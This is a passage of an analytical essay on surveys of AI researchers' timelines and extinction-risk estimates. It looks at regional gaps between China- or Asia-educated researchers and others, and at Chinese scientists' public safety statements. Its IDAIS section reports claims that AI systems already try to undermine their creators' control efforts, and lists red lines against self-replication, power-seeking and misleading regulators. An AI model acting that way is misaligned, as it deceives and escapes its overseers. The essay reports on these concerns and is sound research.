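Senior researchers were also less likely to respond to the older surveys. In 2016, respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for non-respondents. In 2019, a third of respondents were doctoral students, compared with a fifth of non-respondents. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which uses the same 2019 sample, notes that surveys of AI talent commonly include too many academics.

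The 2023 survey may have included hundreds of researchers working in China, despite the low response. In 2022, 27% of NeurIPS authors worked there. If the share was the same across all six venues, and authors in China responded at the rate found for Asia, about 630 of the 2,778 respondents worked in China. Even half that number would be far more than in 2019, but there are still no separate results for respondents in China.

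This check isn't possible for the surveys run inside China. Zeng and Sun's questionnaire and the student poll were open to anyone in the relevant online community, so there is no list of people who were invited but didn't respond.

### An 11-year gap without any disagreement

Response rates can distort a comparison between regions when researchers' beliefs affect whether they respond. For example, two groups might each have 1,000 researchers, half with a median of 15 years for HLMI and half with a median of 120, like the invented pair of forecasters earlier. If everyone responded, each group's aggregate forecast would reach 50% after about 36 years.

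In the first group, early and late forecasters both respond at a rate of 15%. The survey hears from 75 of each and gets the right answer, 36 years. In the second group, early forecasters respond at 20% and late ones at 10%, so the survey hears from 100 early forecasters and 50 late ones. Early forecasters are now two thirds of the respondents, and their averaged curve reaches 50% when

(2/3) · 2^(−t/15) + (1/3) · 2^(−t/120) = 1/2

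which happens at about 25 years. An 11-year gap has appeared between two groups with identical beliefs, as large as the one Grace and colleagues found in 2023. A check like theirs would not notice anything wrong, since 15% of each group responded.

This shows only what could have happened. Selection could just as easily hide a real difference. If 20% of the late forecasters in the second group had responded, and 10% of the others, the group's forecast would have been 58 years.

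The 44-year gap of 2016 is much harder to produce this way. In the earlier example with medians of 15 and 150 years, early forecasters had to make up 60% of respondents with Asian degrees and 31% of those with North American degrees. If the true share was 45% in both groups, early forecasters with Asian degrees would have to respond 1.8 times as often as late ones, while late forecasters with North American degrees would have to respond 1.8 times as often as early ones. The 2016 invitation did not mention the topic, so it is hard to see how response rates could have differed so much, and in opposite directions.

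The 2023 invitation revealed a little more, giving the topic as "the future of AI progress" and linking to the earlier surveys, so recipients could find out what the questions would be. Grace and colleagues respond to the concern about selection by noting that they kept the description vague, paid respondents and sent at least four reminders, which should all bring in researchers with no special interest in HLMI. They also point out that only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

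These figures make it unlikely that committed enthusiasts or opponents dominated the sample. The evidence is weaker with a lower cutoff, since 1,113 respondents, about 40%, had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts. How much someone has thought about them also doesn't indicate their attitude toward AI. A researcher who is generally excited about AI but has never thought about HLMI may be more likely both to open the survey and to give an early date. Selection would create a regional gap only if this effect were stronger in one region than in another, which the reply doesn't address.

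Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought HLMI was unlikely or a confused idea would refuse to take part, as one conference speaker did, writing "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To find out what non-respondents believed, they picked 28 at random and pressed them by personal email to respond. Three responded, and all three expected HLMI earlier than the average for their group. This is the opposite of what Müller and Bostrom had feared, but three people are too few to settle the matter.

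### Researchers who left China

Most respondents to the 2019 survey who were educated in Asia worked outside it. Many had probably left soon after their first degree, since only 9% of the sample had done or were doing a doctorate in Asia.

Other data show the same for China. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, used a sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. Of those with Chinese undergraduate degrees, 56% were at American institutions and 37% at Chinese ones. Of the 100 people in the sample who had studied in China and were doing research in the United States, 87 were still at American institutions six years later and ten had moved to Chinese ones.

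According to the Carnegie Endowment, the share of China-educated NeurIPS authors working in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. The 2023 survey drew on authors from 2022, so most of its China-educated researchers probably lived in China, while most of those in the 2019 survey had probably emigrated.

A change like this can move a forecast on its own. Suppose that China-educated researchers who stay in China have a median forecast of 18 years, and those who leave have a median of 30. If 37% of the group works in China, its averaged curve reaches 50% after about 24.6 years. If 69% does, the curve reaches 50% after about 20.9 years, almost four years sooner, even though no individual forecast has changed.

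It is not known whether emigrants expect HLMI later than those who stay. People who move abroad for a career in AI may have been unusually excited about it from the start, which would make their forecasts earlier. Years among American colleagues could make them later. The 2016 and 2019 surveys largely compared people who had left home with people who had not, because most American-educated researchers stay in the United States (89% in 2025). Some of the gap between Asia and North America could therefore be a difference between migrants and non-migrants. A first test would be to compare the forecasts of Asian-educated researchers who left and those who stayed.

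Classifying people by their degrees also puts some of them in the wrong group, which usually makes a gap look smaller. If a fifth of each group really belonged in the other, a true difference would appear at only 60% of its size on the logarithmic scale that Zhang and colleagues used. Their factor of 1.6 between North American and Asian dates would then correspond to a true factor of about 2.2. This is an extreme case, because the estimate of up to 20% is for countries, and mistakes between regions should be rarer.

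### Age, field and employer

A regional gap could also come from differences in age, field or employer. Age is an obvious factor to check because many of China's researchers are students. Neither the 2016 nor the 2023 survey found that forecasts varied with seniority, but the 2023 test was weak because it split about 200 people into four groups of 36 to 65.

Employer doesn't seem to explain the gap either. When Zhang and colleagues added workplace, citations, conference and familiarity with AI safety to the personal characteristics in their largest regression, the coefficient for an Asian degree hardly changed (from −0.472 to −0.495). In that model, academics' dates were about 1.2 times as far away as other respondents', a difference that could be chance. If 80% of one region's respondents were academics and 40% of the other's, that difference would put the regions' typical dates about 7%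 apart, compared with the actual gap of around 60%.

Research field, which none of these regressions includes, is harder to rule out, but its effect would have to be enormous. Suppose that 60% of Asian-educated respondents and 30% of North American-educated ones worked in a fast-moving subfield. To produce the whole 2019 difference, people in that subfield would need dates almost five times as close as everyone else's:

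e^(0.472 / 0.3) ≈ 4.8

Field may therefore contribute to the gap, but it probably isn't the whole explanation.

These models also omit the country where respondents work, although Zhang and colleagues had looked it up. Only about 35 of their 289 forecasters would have been working in Asia, too few for a reliable estimate. The 2023 sample is probably large enough to separate the effect of having studied in China from the effect of working there, if someone adds each respondent's current country to the data.

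## Wording, translation and willingness to answer frankly

Survey answers may depend on the wording, the language and what respondents feel safe saying. In the 2023 conference survey, changing the wording of the HLMI question moved the forecast by 17 years, more than the 11-year gap between Asian-educated respondents and everyone else. But the team assigned the wordings at random, so they are unlikely to have caused that gap on their own. Translation and candor matter most for surveys run inside China, where they probably affect answers about risk and government policy more than forecast dates.

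### How far the wording moves a forecast

Grace and colleagues gave each person the same one of the two framings throughout the survey. Among the 875 people who saw the fixed-probabilities framing, the pooled forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years. It took 34 years among the 837 who saw the fixed-years framing, and other wordings also produced different dates.

| Question in the 2023 survey | Years until human-level performance |
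|---|---|
| HLMI, fixed-probabilities framing | 17 |
| The respondent's own field, projected from its progress so far | 19 |
| HLMI, both framings together | 24 |
| HLMI, fixed-years framing | 34 |
| Full automation of labor | 93 |

For the second row, respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their field had covered since they joined it. The team extended that rate into the future and took the median.

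In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the date for full automation of labor was more than 60 years later than the date for HLMI. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science. This may contribute to the gap, but it seems unlikely to account for most of a 69-year difference.

A researcher with a settled view of when machines will match people should give roughly the same date however the question is worded. Many respondents evidently had no settled view and formed one while answering. Grace and colleagues accept that wording effects this large are a reason not to treat any of the pooled dates as accurate.

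The effect on regional comparisons is much smaller, because about half of each region's respondents saw each framing. With 624 Asian-educated respondents and 985 others, chance would rarely make the two groups' shares differ by more than five percentage points. On exponential curves with medians of 17 and 34 years, an evenly split group reaches 50% when

½ · 2^(−t/17) + ½ · 2^(−t/34) = ½

which happens at 23.6 years, close to the 24 that the survey found. If 55% of a group had seen the earlier framing, it would reach 50% at 22.8 years. An unlucky split could therefore explain less than one of the 11 years.

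Even with random assignment, framing can create a gap between the groups if they react differently to the same framing. Suppose everyone would say 17 years in the fixed-probabilities framing, but in the fixed-years framing Asian-educated respondents would say 19 years and the others 55. The pooled forecasts would then be about 18 years for the Asian-educated group and 29 for everyone else, which match the rough estimates for 2023 given earlier. The fixed-years result for the whole sample would be about 35 years, almost exactly the real figure.

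So the published totals are compatible with a regional gap under only one framing. But the two groups would have to react very differently to the framing, with one shifting by two years and the other by 38. The 2016 regression did not test for this, since it apparently included region and framing as separate factors. Anyone with the 2023 answers and the respondents' regions could check by comparing the regions within each framing.

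### Objections to the extinction questions

Some researchers object that the risk questions encourage alarming answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined to take it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many questions come from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Respondents must assume for some of them that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he thinks almost any answer to these could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, partly because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

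Katja Grace replies that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. Some critics also suspect that funding from effective altruist organizations, several of which campaign on AI risk, influenced the questions. Grace answers that she has written at length about arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think.

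Dietterich's point about assuming HLMI does not seem to explain the high numbers. The direct extinction questions did not include that assumption, yet their medians were just as high or higher.

The doubt about whether respondents' answers reflect careful analysis is harder to dismiss. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the question gave examples of very unlikely events. Grace and colleagues expect AI researchers to be less easily swayed because they are used to numbers. This is plausible, but the survey did not test it by giving some respondents such examples.

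The median of 5% could therefore be much too high as a measure of what researchers in every region believe. That alone would not make the Asian-educated median higher than the others, but it could if the regions differed in how people treat a question whose premise they reject. Dietterich refused to answer. Someone else might supply a number anyway, as if on an exam, and nobody knows whether that number would be high or low.

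### Strong AI, survival and safety in Chinese

Surveys run in Chinese have a further problem because several key terms have no exact Chinese equivalent. The table gives common translations, but individual surveys may have used others.

| English term | Chinese term | Literal meaning | Other ways to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI | 强人工智能 | Strong artificial intelligence | Superintelligence; a machine with a real mind; any very capable AI |
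| Artificial general intelligence | 通用人工智能 | General-purpose artificial intelligence | A system with many uses, such as a chatbot |
| Superintelligence | 超级智能 | Super intelligence | AI that is merely better than people at many things |
| Existential risk | 生存风险 | Survival risk | A threat to people's livelihoods |
| AI safety | 人工智能安全 | AI safety or AI security | Protection against hacking, data leaks or threats to the state |

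The term for general AI probably makes forecasts earlier, because a respondent who takes "general-purpose" literally may think such AI nearly exists already. The term "strong AI" could make them earlier or later. A participant in Zeng and Sun's survey who took it to mean superintelligence would probably give a later date and see more danger than one who took it to mean human-level AI.

Survey wording probably makes respondents look more worried about existential risk than they are. The word 生存 can mean making a living as well as staying alive. If Zeng and Sun's question used it, some of the 68% who saw a risk to humans may have been thinking of jobs, since participants often mentioned unemployment as a worry. A smaller effect goes in the other direction, because a question about survival leaves out a permanent loss of human control, which specialists count as an existential risk even if everyone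 survives.

The word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both safety and security, so questions about "AI safety" will tend to draw more support in Chinese than in English. Someone who worries only about stolen data can agree that 安全 should have a higher priority. This may partly explain why 91% of participants in the 2023 Chinese survey wanted a compulsory framework for the ethics, safety and governance of large models. The conference surveys avoided the ambiguity by defining safety research, in English, as work to reduce the risks of AI systems.

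Back-translation is a common way to check for changes in meaning. One translator puts the questionnaire into Chinese, and a second, who has not seen the original, puts it back into English. If "AI safety research" returns as "AI security research", the team knows to add a definition or an example. The check would also reveal the student poll's replacement of "transformative AI" with "frontier AI", which can describe today's best models.

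Back-translation can miss mistakes that only ordinary readers would make. A translator who knows the field will turn 生存风险 back into "existential risk", so the wording passes, even if an accountant answering on WeChat thinks it refers to earning a living. Interviews in which people explain a question in their own words are better at finding such misreadings. Grace and colleagues tested their new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students, but their survey was in English.

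Answering in English can also lead to mistakes for people who grew up speaking Chinese. The HLMI definition has several conditions, and missing one can change the date a respondent gives. Someone who overlooks "every task" will probably give an earlier date. Overlooking "feasibility, not adoption" will lead to a later one, because the respondent will add the time it takes employers to buy the machines.

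Language is unlikely to be the main cause of the regional gap. Most European-educated respondents also read the questions in a second language, yet in 2016 they gave later dates than Asian-educated respondents. The early Asian forecasts that year did not come only from people who had studied in China, and Indian universities teach largely in English.

### Whether a "3" means the same in Beijing and Boston

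A perfect translation does not guarantee that people will use the answer scale in the same way. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* gives the example of an economy that looks moderate to a Yemeni and destitute to a Kuwaiti. Measurement equivalence requires both that the question has the same meaning in each group and that people with the same opinion choose the same answer. A simple model of a rating is

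answer = a + b × opinion

where *a* is how high a group tends to answer in general, and *b* is how far its answers move when opinions change. Researchers can compare two groups' averages safely only if *a* and *b* are the same in both. If *a* is 0.3 points higher in one group, its average will be 0.3 points higher even when opinions are identical.

In the 2019 survey, Asian-educated respondents rated the importance of aligning AI with human values 0.33 points higher than North Americans did. A general habit of choosing higher ratings could produce that difference, but China-educated respondents, at least, didn't show one. They gave preventing critical failures almost the same rating as US-educated respondents did, and preventing abusive surveillance a lower one. Their high rating for alignment therefore more likely reflects how important they think alignment is.

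Zhang and colleagues' ratings allow this check only because the survey had many similar items. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposes a more direct way to measure differences in how people use a scale. Respondents rate themselves and then rate several invented people, whose short descriptions are called anchoring vignettes. Everyone reads the same vignettes, so differences in how respondents rate the invented people show differences in how they use the scale.

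One of the first applications compared China with Mexico. Respondents rated how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The vignettes described people without clean drinking water who had varying power to change that, for example because the opposition candidate they supported was about to win. The data set *mexchn* has valid answers from 371 Chinese and 551 Mexican respondents. Chinese respondents reported having more say than Mexican respondents, but the order reversed after the answers were corrected using the vignettes.

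The same method would work for AI risk. A survey could ask researchers to rate their worry about human extinction from 1 (not at all worried) to 5 (extremely worried), and then to rate, on the same scale, the worry of three invented colleagues who put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, 5% and 30%.

| Who is rated | Rating by a researcher in Beijing | Rating by a researcher in Boston |
|---|---|---|
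| Colleague who says 0.1% | 1 | 2 |
| Colleague who says 5% | 2 | 4 |
| Colleague who says 30% | 4 | 5 |
| The researcher's own worry | 3 | 3 |

Both researchers call themselves a 3, but the one in Beijing is more worried than the colleague in the vignette who says 5%, and the one in Boston is less worried than that colleague, so the same answer reflects different levels of worry. The correction works only if people judge themselves by the standard they apply to the colleagues in the vignettes, and if both researchers understand the descriptions the same way, so a poor translation would ruin it. No published survey of AI researchers in China seems to have used vignettes.

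### Middle answers and high numbers

Psychologists have found that East Asians and North Americans use rating scales somewhat differently. In 1995 Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson compared high school students in Taiwan, Japan, Canada and the United States. The Taiwanese and Japanese students chose the middle of the scale more often than the Canadian and American students, and the American students chose the ends more often than the other three groups. The differences were small and did not change how the groups compared on average.

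A tendency to choose middle answers would hide both strong worry and strong enthusiasm, making a group look less decided than it is. It probably had little effect on the Beijing student poll's results on government regulation and AI's benefits, since few students gave neutral answers to those questions.

Findings about rating scales may not apply to probabilities. J. Frank Yates and colleagues found that Chinese students were more overconfident than American students when estimating the probability that their answers to general-knowledge questions were correct. If Chinese AI researchers are similarly overconfident, their forecasts might be too certain, but we can't infer from this whether their dates would be too early or too late.

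A different habit could explain much of the 2023 regional pattern, if Asian-educated respondents tend to give higher numbers whenever a survey asks how likely something is. In the fixed-years framing, higher numbers would make HLMI look closer. An exponential forecast with a median of 29 years gives probabilities of 21%, 38% and 62% for the next 10, 20 and 40 years. With a median of 18 years, the probabilities are 32%, 54% and 79%. Raising each answer in the first forecast by roughly a quarter to a half of its value produces the second.

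The same habit would raise answers to the direct questions about extinction, and the Asian-educated median was higher on those questions. It would have less effect when respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, because they could not raise every number at once. On that question, the medians for extremely bad outcomes were equal.

This is a conjecture, and there is no direct evidence that the habit exists, but it can be tested. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the survey supplies the percentages and respondents give years, so if the conjecture is right, the gap should be much smaller there or disappear. A gap of similar size in both framings would be strong evidence against it.

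### How a list experiment works

People may also understand a question and still give an answer they don't believe. This is called preference falsification, and it is a particular concern in China, where criticizing the government can be risky. Political scientists estimate how common it is with list experiments, which let people express a view without revealing that they personally hold it.

The researchers divide respondents at random into two groups. People in the first group see a list of harmless items and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. People in the second group do the same with the sensitive item added to the list. Because the groups are otherwise alike, the difference between their average counts estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive item.

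Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin’s popularity (still) real?*, give an example from Russia in January 2015. People who saw a list of three politicians supported 1.11 of them on average. With Vladimir Putin added, the average was 1.92, so

1.92 − 1.11 = 0.81

and an estimated 81% supported Putin. When the survey asked directly, 86% said they did, so there was little sign of people hiding their views.

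In China the differences have often been larger. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang 2022) reports an online survey of 1,602 people between April and June 2018. Its basic list asked how many of four groups people trusted: neighbors, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users and the police. Some respondents saw a fifth group, either the central or the local government. A separate list measured support for abolishing the limit on presidential terms, as China had done that March. The paper compares its results with an earlier face-to-face survey by the political scientist Wenfang Tang. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg 2018) reports four list experiments on support for the regime from another online survey.

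| Study | Opinion | Direct question | List experiment | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenfang Tang, 2012–13 | Trusts the central government | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Trusts the central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Trusts the local government | 72.3% | 67% | 5.3 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Supports removing the term limit | 59.6% | 37% | 22.6 |
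| Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018 | Four measures of support for the regime | Not given | Not given | 16 to 22 |

Another online study, by Li, Shi and Zhu, found a 28-point difference for trust in national leaders. The estimates vary widely, but all suggest that people overstate their support when asked directly. The term-limit row leaves out people who gave a neutral answer to the direct question. In the list experiment, only 44% of those people supported the change, so people often answered "neutral" to avoid saying they disagreed.

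List experiments can exaggerate how much people hide their views, however. People tend to undercount when a list is longer, which makes the added item look less popular than it is. Frye and colleagues checked for this by adding politicians whom Russians had no reason to fear. In 2021, 56% of respondents said directly that they supported Fidel Castro, but the list experiment put his support at 34%. Few Russians would have been afraid to admit that they disliked Castro, so the method probably produced most of the 22-point difference. A similar error might explain much of the apparent falsification in China. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) also cites recent evidence that people in autocracies hide their views less than researchers often assume.

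Nicholson and Huang used the same basic list to ask about central and local government. If undercounting lowered both estimates equally, and nobody was hiding trust in local government, their results suggest that undercounting lowered each estimate by no more than about 5 points. That would leave at least 8 of the 13.7 points for the central government, though the margins of error are wide.

### What this means for answers about AI

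None of these experiments asked about AI, and no HLMI forecast is clearly the politically safe answer, though a researcher in China who wanted to sound supportive of national ambitions might give an earlier date. Most Asian-educated respondents in 2019 worked outside Asia. If the same was true in 2016, fear of the authorities in China is a poor explanation for the 44-year gap.

Calling AI dangerous is not dissent in China, because the government also talks about the dangers. Supporting a pause is more awkward, because the government wants the industry to grow quickly. Candor is most doubtful on questions about the state, such as whether it should regulate AI, whether surveillance is a problem and how much people trust the Chinese military. I expect people in China to sound more supportive of the government on these questions than they are. Chinese researchers in the United States might feel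 the opposite pressure, especially when an American team asks about the Chinese military.

The people who answer AI surveys may also be more cautious than average. Robinson and Tannenberg found more self-censorship among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents, and Nicholson and Huang found more overstatement among people with high incomes. AI researchers tend to be well paid and live in cities, and many are young. The students in the Beijing poll also had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid, which probably made them feel less anonymous.

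The list experiments give a rough idea of how much this could change the student results. Support for a pause was 35%, compared with 51% among American adults. If the students understated their support by 13.7 points, the amount by which people overstated their trust in the central government, most of that 16-point gap would disappear. Falsification is less likely to explain the extinction results. 17% of students thought AI could threaten the human race, compared with 44% of American adults in a similar poll. Closing that 27-point gap would take about as much falsification as the highest Chinese estimate, 28 points, on a much less political subject. Support for government regulation was 85% and would still be a majority after subtracting 28 points.

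A list experiment on AI researchers would be difficult because the method needs many respondents. Frye and colleagues surveyed about 1,600 people, and their estimate of 81% still had a margin of error of around 10 points. With the roughly 300 researchers in China who answered the 2024 London survey, the margin would be about 24 points.

### Perhaps they are simply more optimistic

Alternatively, the answers may be sincere, and researchers educated in Asia may really expect more from technology. People who have seen their country change very quickly might reasonably expect AI to change quickly too. The Chinese public is also unusually positive about AI in international polls, though some of those polls may overstate this optimism.

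The conference surveys mostly fit this explanation. In 2016, Asian-educated respondents gave earlier dates than North Americans for single jobs as well as for HLMI. In 2023, they gave higher probabilities to good outcomes. A habit of choosing cautious middle answers would not produce the 2023 result, since people with that habit should divide the 100% more evenly among the possible outcomes, and the Asian-educated medians are no more even than the North American ones.

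The Asian-educated group's higher median for extinction fits a belief that AI will be very powerful, for good or ill, rather than simple optimism. A person with that belief could expect HLMI early, hope for rapid improvements in human life and still see a substantial chance of disaster. The main alternative explanation is a habit of giving high numbers, which would also produce early dates and a high extinction estimate. But that habit doesn't explain why the group favored the good outcomes when its answers had to add up to 100%.

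Much of the gap in timelines most likely reflects a sincere difference in expectations. Fear and translation have little effect on answers to a question in English about dates, and random assignment limits the effect of framing. Inside China, optimism about AI is much harder to separate from the way people answer surveys. Nicholson and Huang found that people who were satisfied with their lives overstated their trust in the government more than dissatisfied people did, so the most cheerful respondents' answers may need the largest correction.

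## What Chinese scientists say outside surveys

Several of China's best-known AI scientists have warned under their own names that AI could be catastrophic for humanity. At least four scientists working in China signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction. Nineteen AI researchers and company leaders there have signed at least one of the first four statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West. Scientists in China who openly dismiss the danger are harder to find, though that doesn't mean they are rare.

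### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023. The signatories agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) reported more than 370 signatories at the launch, including three Chinese experts: Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University, and Yi Zeng, whose group ran the two surveys of AI opinion inside China. The list also includes Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute.

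The statement includes no probability or date. Someone could sign it, or answer yes to Zeng and Sun's question, with almost any estimate of the risk except one very close to zero.

### What the International Dialogues agreed

Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, convened the first dialogue with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent Western AI scientists. It took place near Oxford in October 2023, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), an announcement from CHAI, Russell's research center at Berkeley.

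The table draws on the signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The two lists differ on whether Ya-Qin Zhang signed in Venice, and the table treats him as having signed.

| Dialogue | Signers | Signers working in China | AI researchers and company leaders in China signing for the first time |
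|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 19 | 4 | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng, HongJiang Zhang |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 | Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong, Li Hang (ByteDance), Zhang Peng (Zhipu), Tian Tian (RealAI) |
| Venice, September 2024 | 32 | 12 | Tang Jie (Zhipu), He Tianxing, Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 15 | Xu Wei, Zhu Yibo (StepFun), Wei Kai, Fu Jie, Pan Xudong |

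Six other people in China who were not AI researchers or heads of AI companies signed at least one of the four statements, including the former diplomat Fu Ying and the policy scholar Xue Lan. Only Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed all four. No signatory listed DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Moonshot as an employer.

The number of signers from China rose from 4 to 15, but this is poor evidence that worry was spreading. The two meetings held in China had the most Chinese signers, and these were easier for Chinese scientists to attend.

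The Oxford statement was general. It asked for coordinated research and governance to keep uncontrolled AI development from posing "unacceptable risks to humanity". The Beijing signers went much further. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and proposed that no AI system should

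- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might do any of these things.

They also wanted governments to register the largest models and training runs, and developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. They said AI developers and government funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. These measures do not amount to a general pause, so the signers' position is compatible with the 2023 Chinese survey, in which many people who built large models opposed a pause but wanted compulsory safety rules.

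The signers in Venice proposed international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies, stronger safety guarantees from developers, and more research on how to verify safety claims. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, their statement describes AI that surpasses human intelligence as likely "in the coming decades", with many experts expecting it imminently. This timeline is consistent with the survey forecasts, but also with nearly any date between the late 2020s and the 2070s.

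The Shanghai statement was about deception. Its signers held that some AI systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. A researcher could accept this claim about the present without having any view on when human-level AI will arrive.

Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed again in 2026, this time the IDAIS London Declaration. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports a more precise forecast, that within a year people with minimal technical skill would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states have had. The signers focused on misuse and treated loss of control as a further challenge.

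Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (Z.ai), is also listed near the top of the individual signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urges governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. Zeng, Guan and colleagues argue for red lines to prevent existential risk, but they also write that AI might help humanity achieve "unprecedented transcendence". Asian-educated respondents to the 2023 conference survey expressed a similar mix of great hope and great fear.

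### What a signature can and cannot show

Signatures show that some prominent people hold a view, but they provide almost no evidence of how common it is, because safety dialogues attract people who care about safety. The 19 names in the table are roughly one in 2,700 of China's active AI researchers, who number about 51,000 by the count cited earlier. If only 1% of those researchers feared a catastrophe, that would still be about 510 people, enough to fill the Chinese seats at every dialogue many times over.

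A survey can estimate how common a view is only among the people it reaches, and the conference surveys have no separate results for researchers working in China. The dialogue participants in the table all work in China, but they weren't selected to be representative.

The statements are also not fully independent of the Chinese surveys. Zeng co-wrote the 2021 survey and signed the extinction statement and three of the IDAIS statements. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence helped invite the senior scientists who answered that survey, most of whom saw an existential risk. Three of the academy's leaders, HongJiang Zhang, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan, later signed IDAIS statements. The statements and surveys may agree partly because they draw on the same circle of people.

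Fear of contradicting the government could also affect what people sign. Chinese officials responded enthusiastically to the Beijing red lines, according to IDAIS. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping said in July that AI should "always remain under human control". Signing a similar statement now carries little political risk. But Ya-Qin Zhang and Zeng were not simply repeating the official position when they signed the extinction statement. They signed it more than a year before a Chinese government framework first described a future loss of control, in September 2024.

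### Why few skeptics are on record

The clearest skeptic is Tieniu Tan, the computer vision professor who lectured the national legislature's standing committee in 2018. Around the time of that lecture, Tan dismissed as hype the claims that AI was about to surpass people in every respect and that robots would rule the world within 30 years. Tan was objecting partly to the dates, well before the current generation of AI, so Tan's view may have changed.

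A milder kind of skepticism concerns how quickly AI will advance. *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, a ChinaTalk essay by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to emerge through interaction with the physical world. They put less weight on an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly designs better versions of itself in software alone. Someone who holds this view would expect more warning before a disaster but could still think the finished system would be dangerous.

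Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's top leaders on AI in April 2025, warned at that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai that self-improving AI could escape human control.

The shortage of named skeptics is weak evidence that skeptics are few. People who fear a catastrophe have a reason to organize meetings and collect signatures, while those who find the idea far-fetched will usually work on something else. In the 2021 survey, more than a quarter of the senior Chinese scientists did not think Strong AI would pose an existential risk, yet hardly any of them seem to have argued this in public.

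### After the warnings from Anthropic

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned in a post that people who develop AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic研究员辞职刷屏，4天7位AI大牛警告，AI或灭绝人类？* (2026) that the post had drawn more than 100 million views in less than a day. The article collected four days of warnings from seven insiders, including Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

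The warnings attracted attention in China, but AI scientists there seem to have published very few responses. Politics may be one reason. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee 2026) reports that the foreign ministry called American proposals for slower development "fearmongering". A Chinese scientist who agreed with Coxon about the danger could quote Xi on human control, but agreeing that companies should slow down would have meant contradicting the ministry.

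Lee also describes a small community in China that works on the risks of the most advanced AI and has much less institutional authority than the security and industrial agencies. The community includes the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which employs several of the IDAIS signers and has drawn up a framework of red and yellow lines.

The closest thing to a response from inside a leading Chinese lab is a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Irene Zhang translates parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026). Liu posted it on September 13, a few days after Coxon's resignation, but a new DeepSeek model was the occasion for the post, and it may not have been a reply to the warnings.

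Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes a model run efficiently on its chips, and expects AI to write them just as well within six months to a year. That is a short timeline, but it covers only one skill. Liu's main fear is that a few companies will control the best AI while everyone else has only weak AI. In the post, Liu singles out Anthropic as a company that should not have such control, and argues for making the most advanced AI open and cheap.

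Liu's stated reasons for carrying on are very similar to those Coxon attributes to Anthropic. Liu writes that holding back would achieve nothing because other companies would develop their models anyway. Coxon says Anthropic understands the risk but stays in the race because it doesn't trust others to be responsible.

Liu also self-censors in the post. After describing a communist future in which everyone lives better, Liu stops for fear that the text won't get past the censors. But the sensitive subject there was communism, and Liu discusses superhuman AI quite freely.

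### Interviews and visitors' impressions

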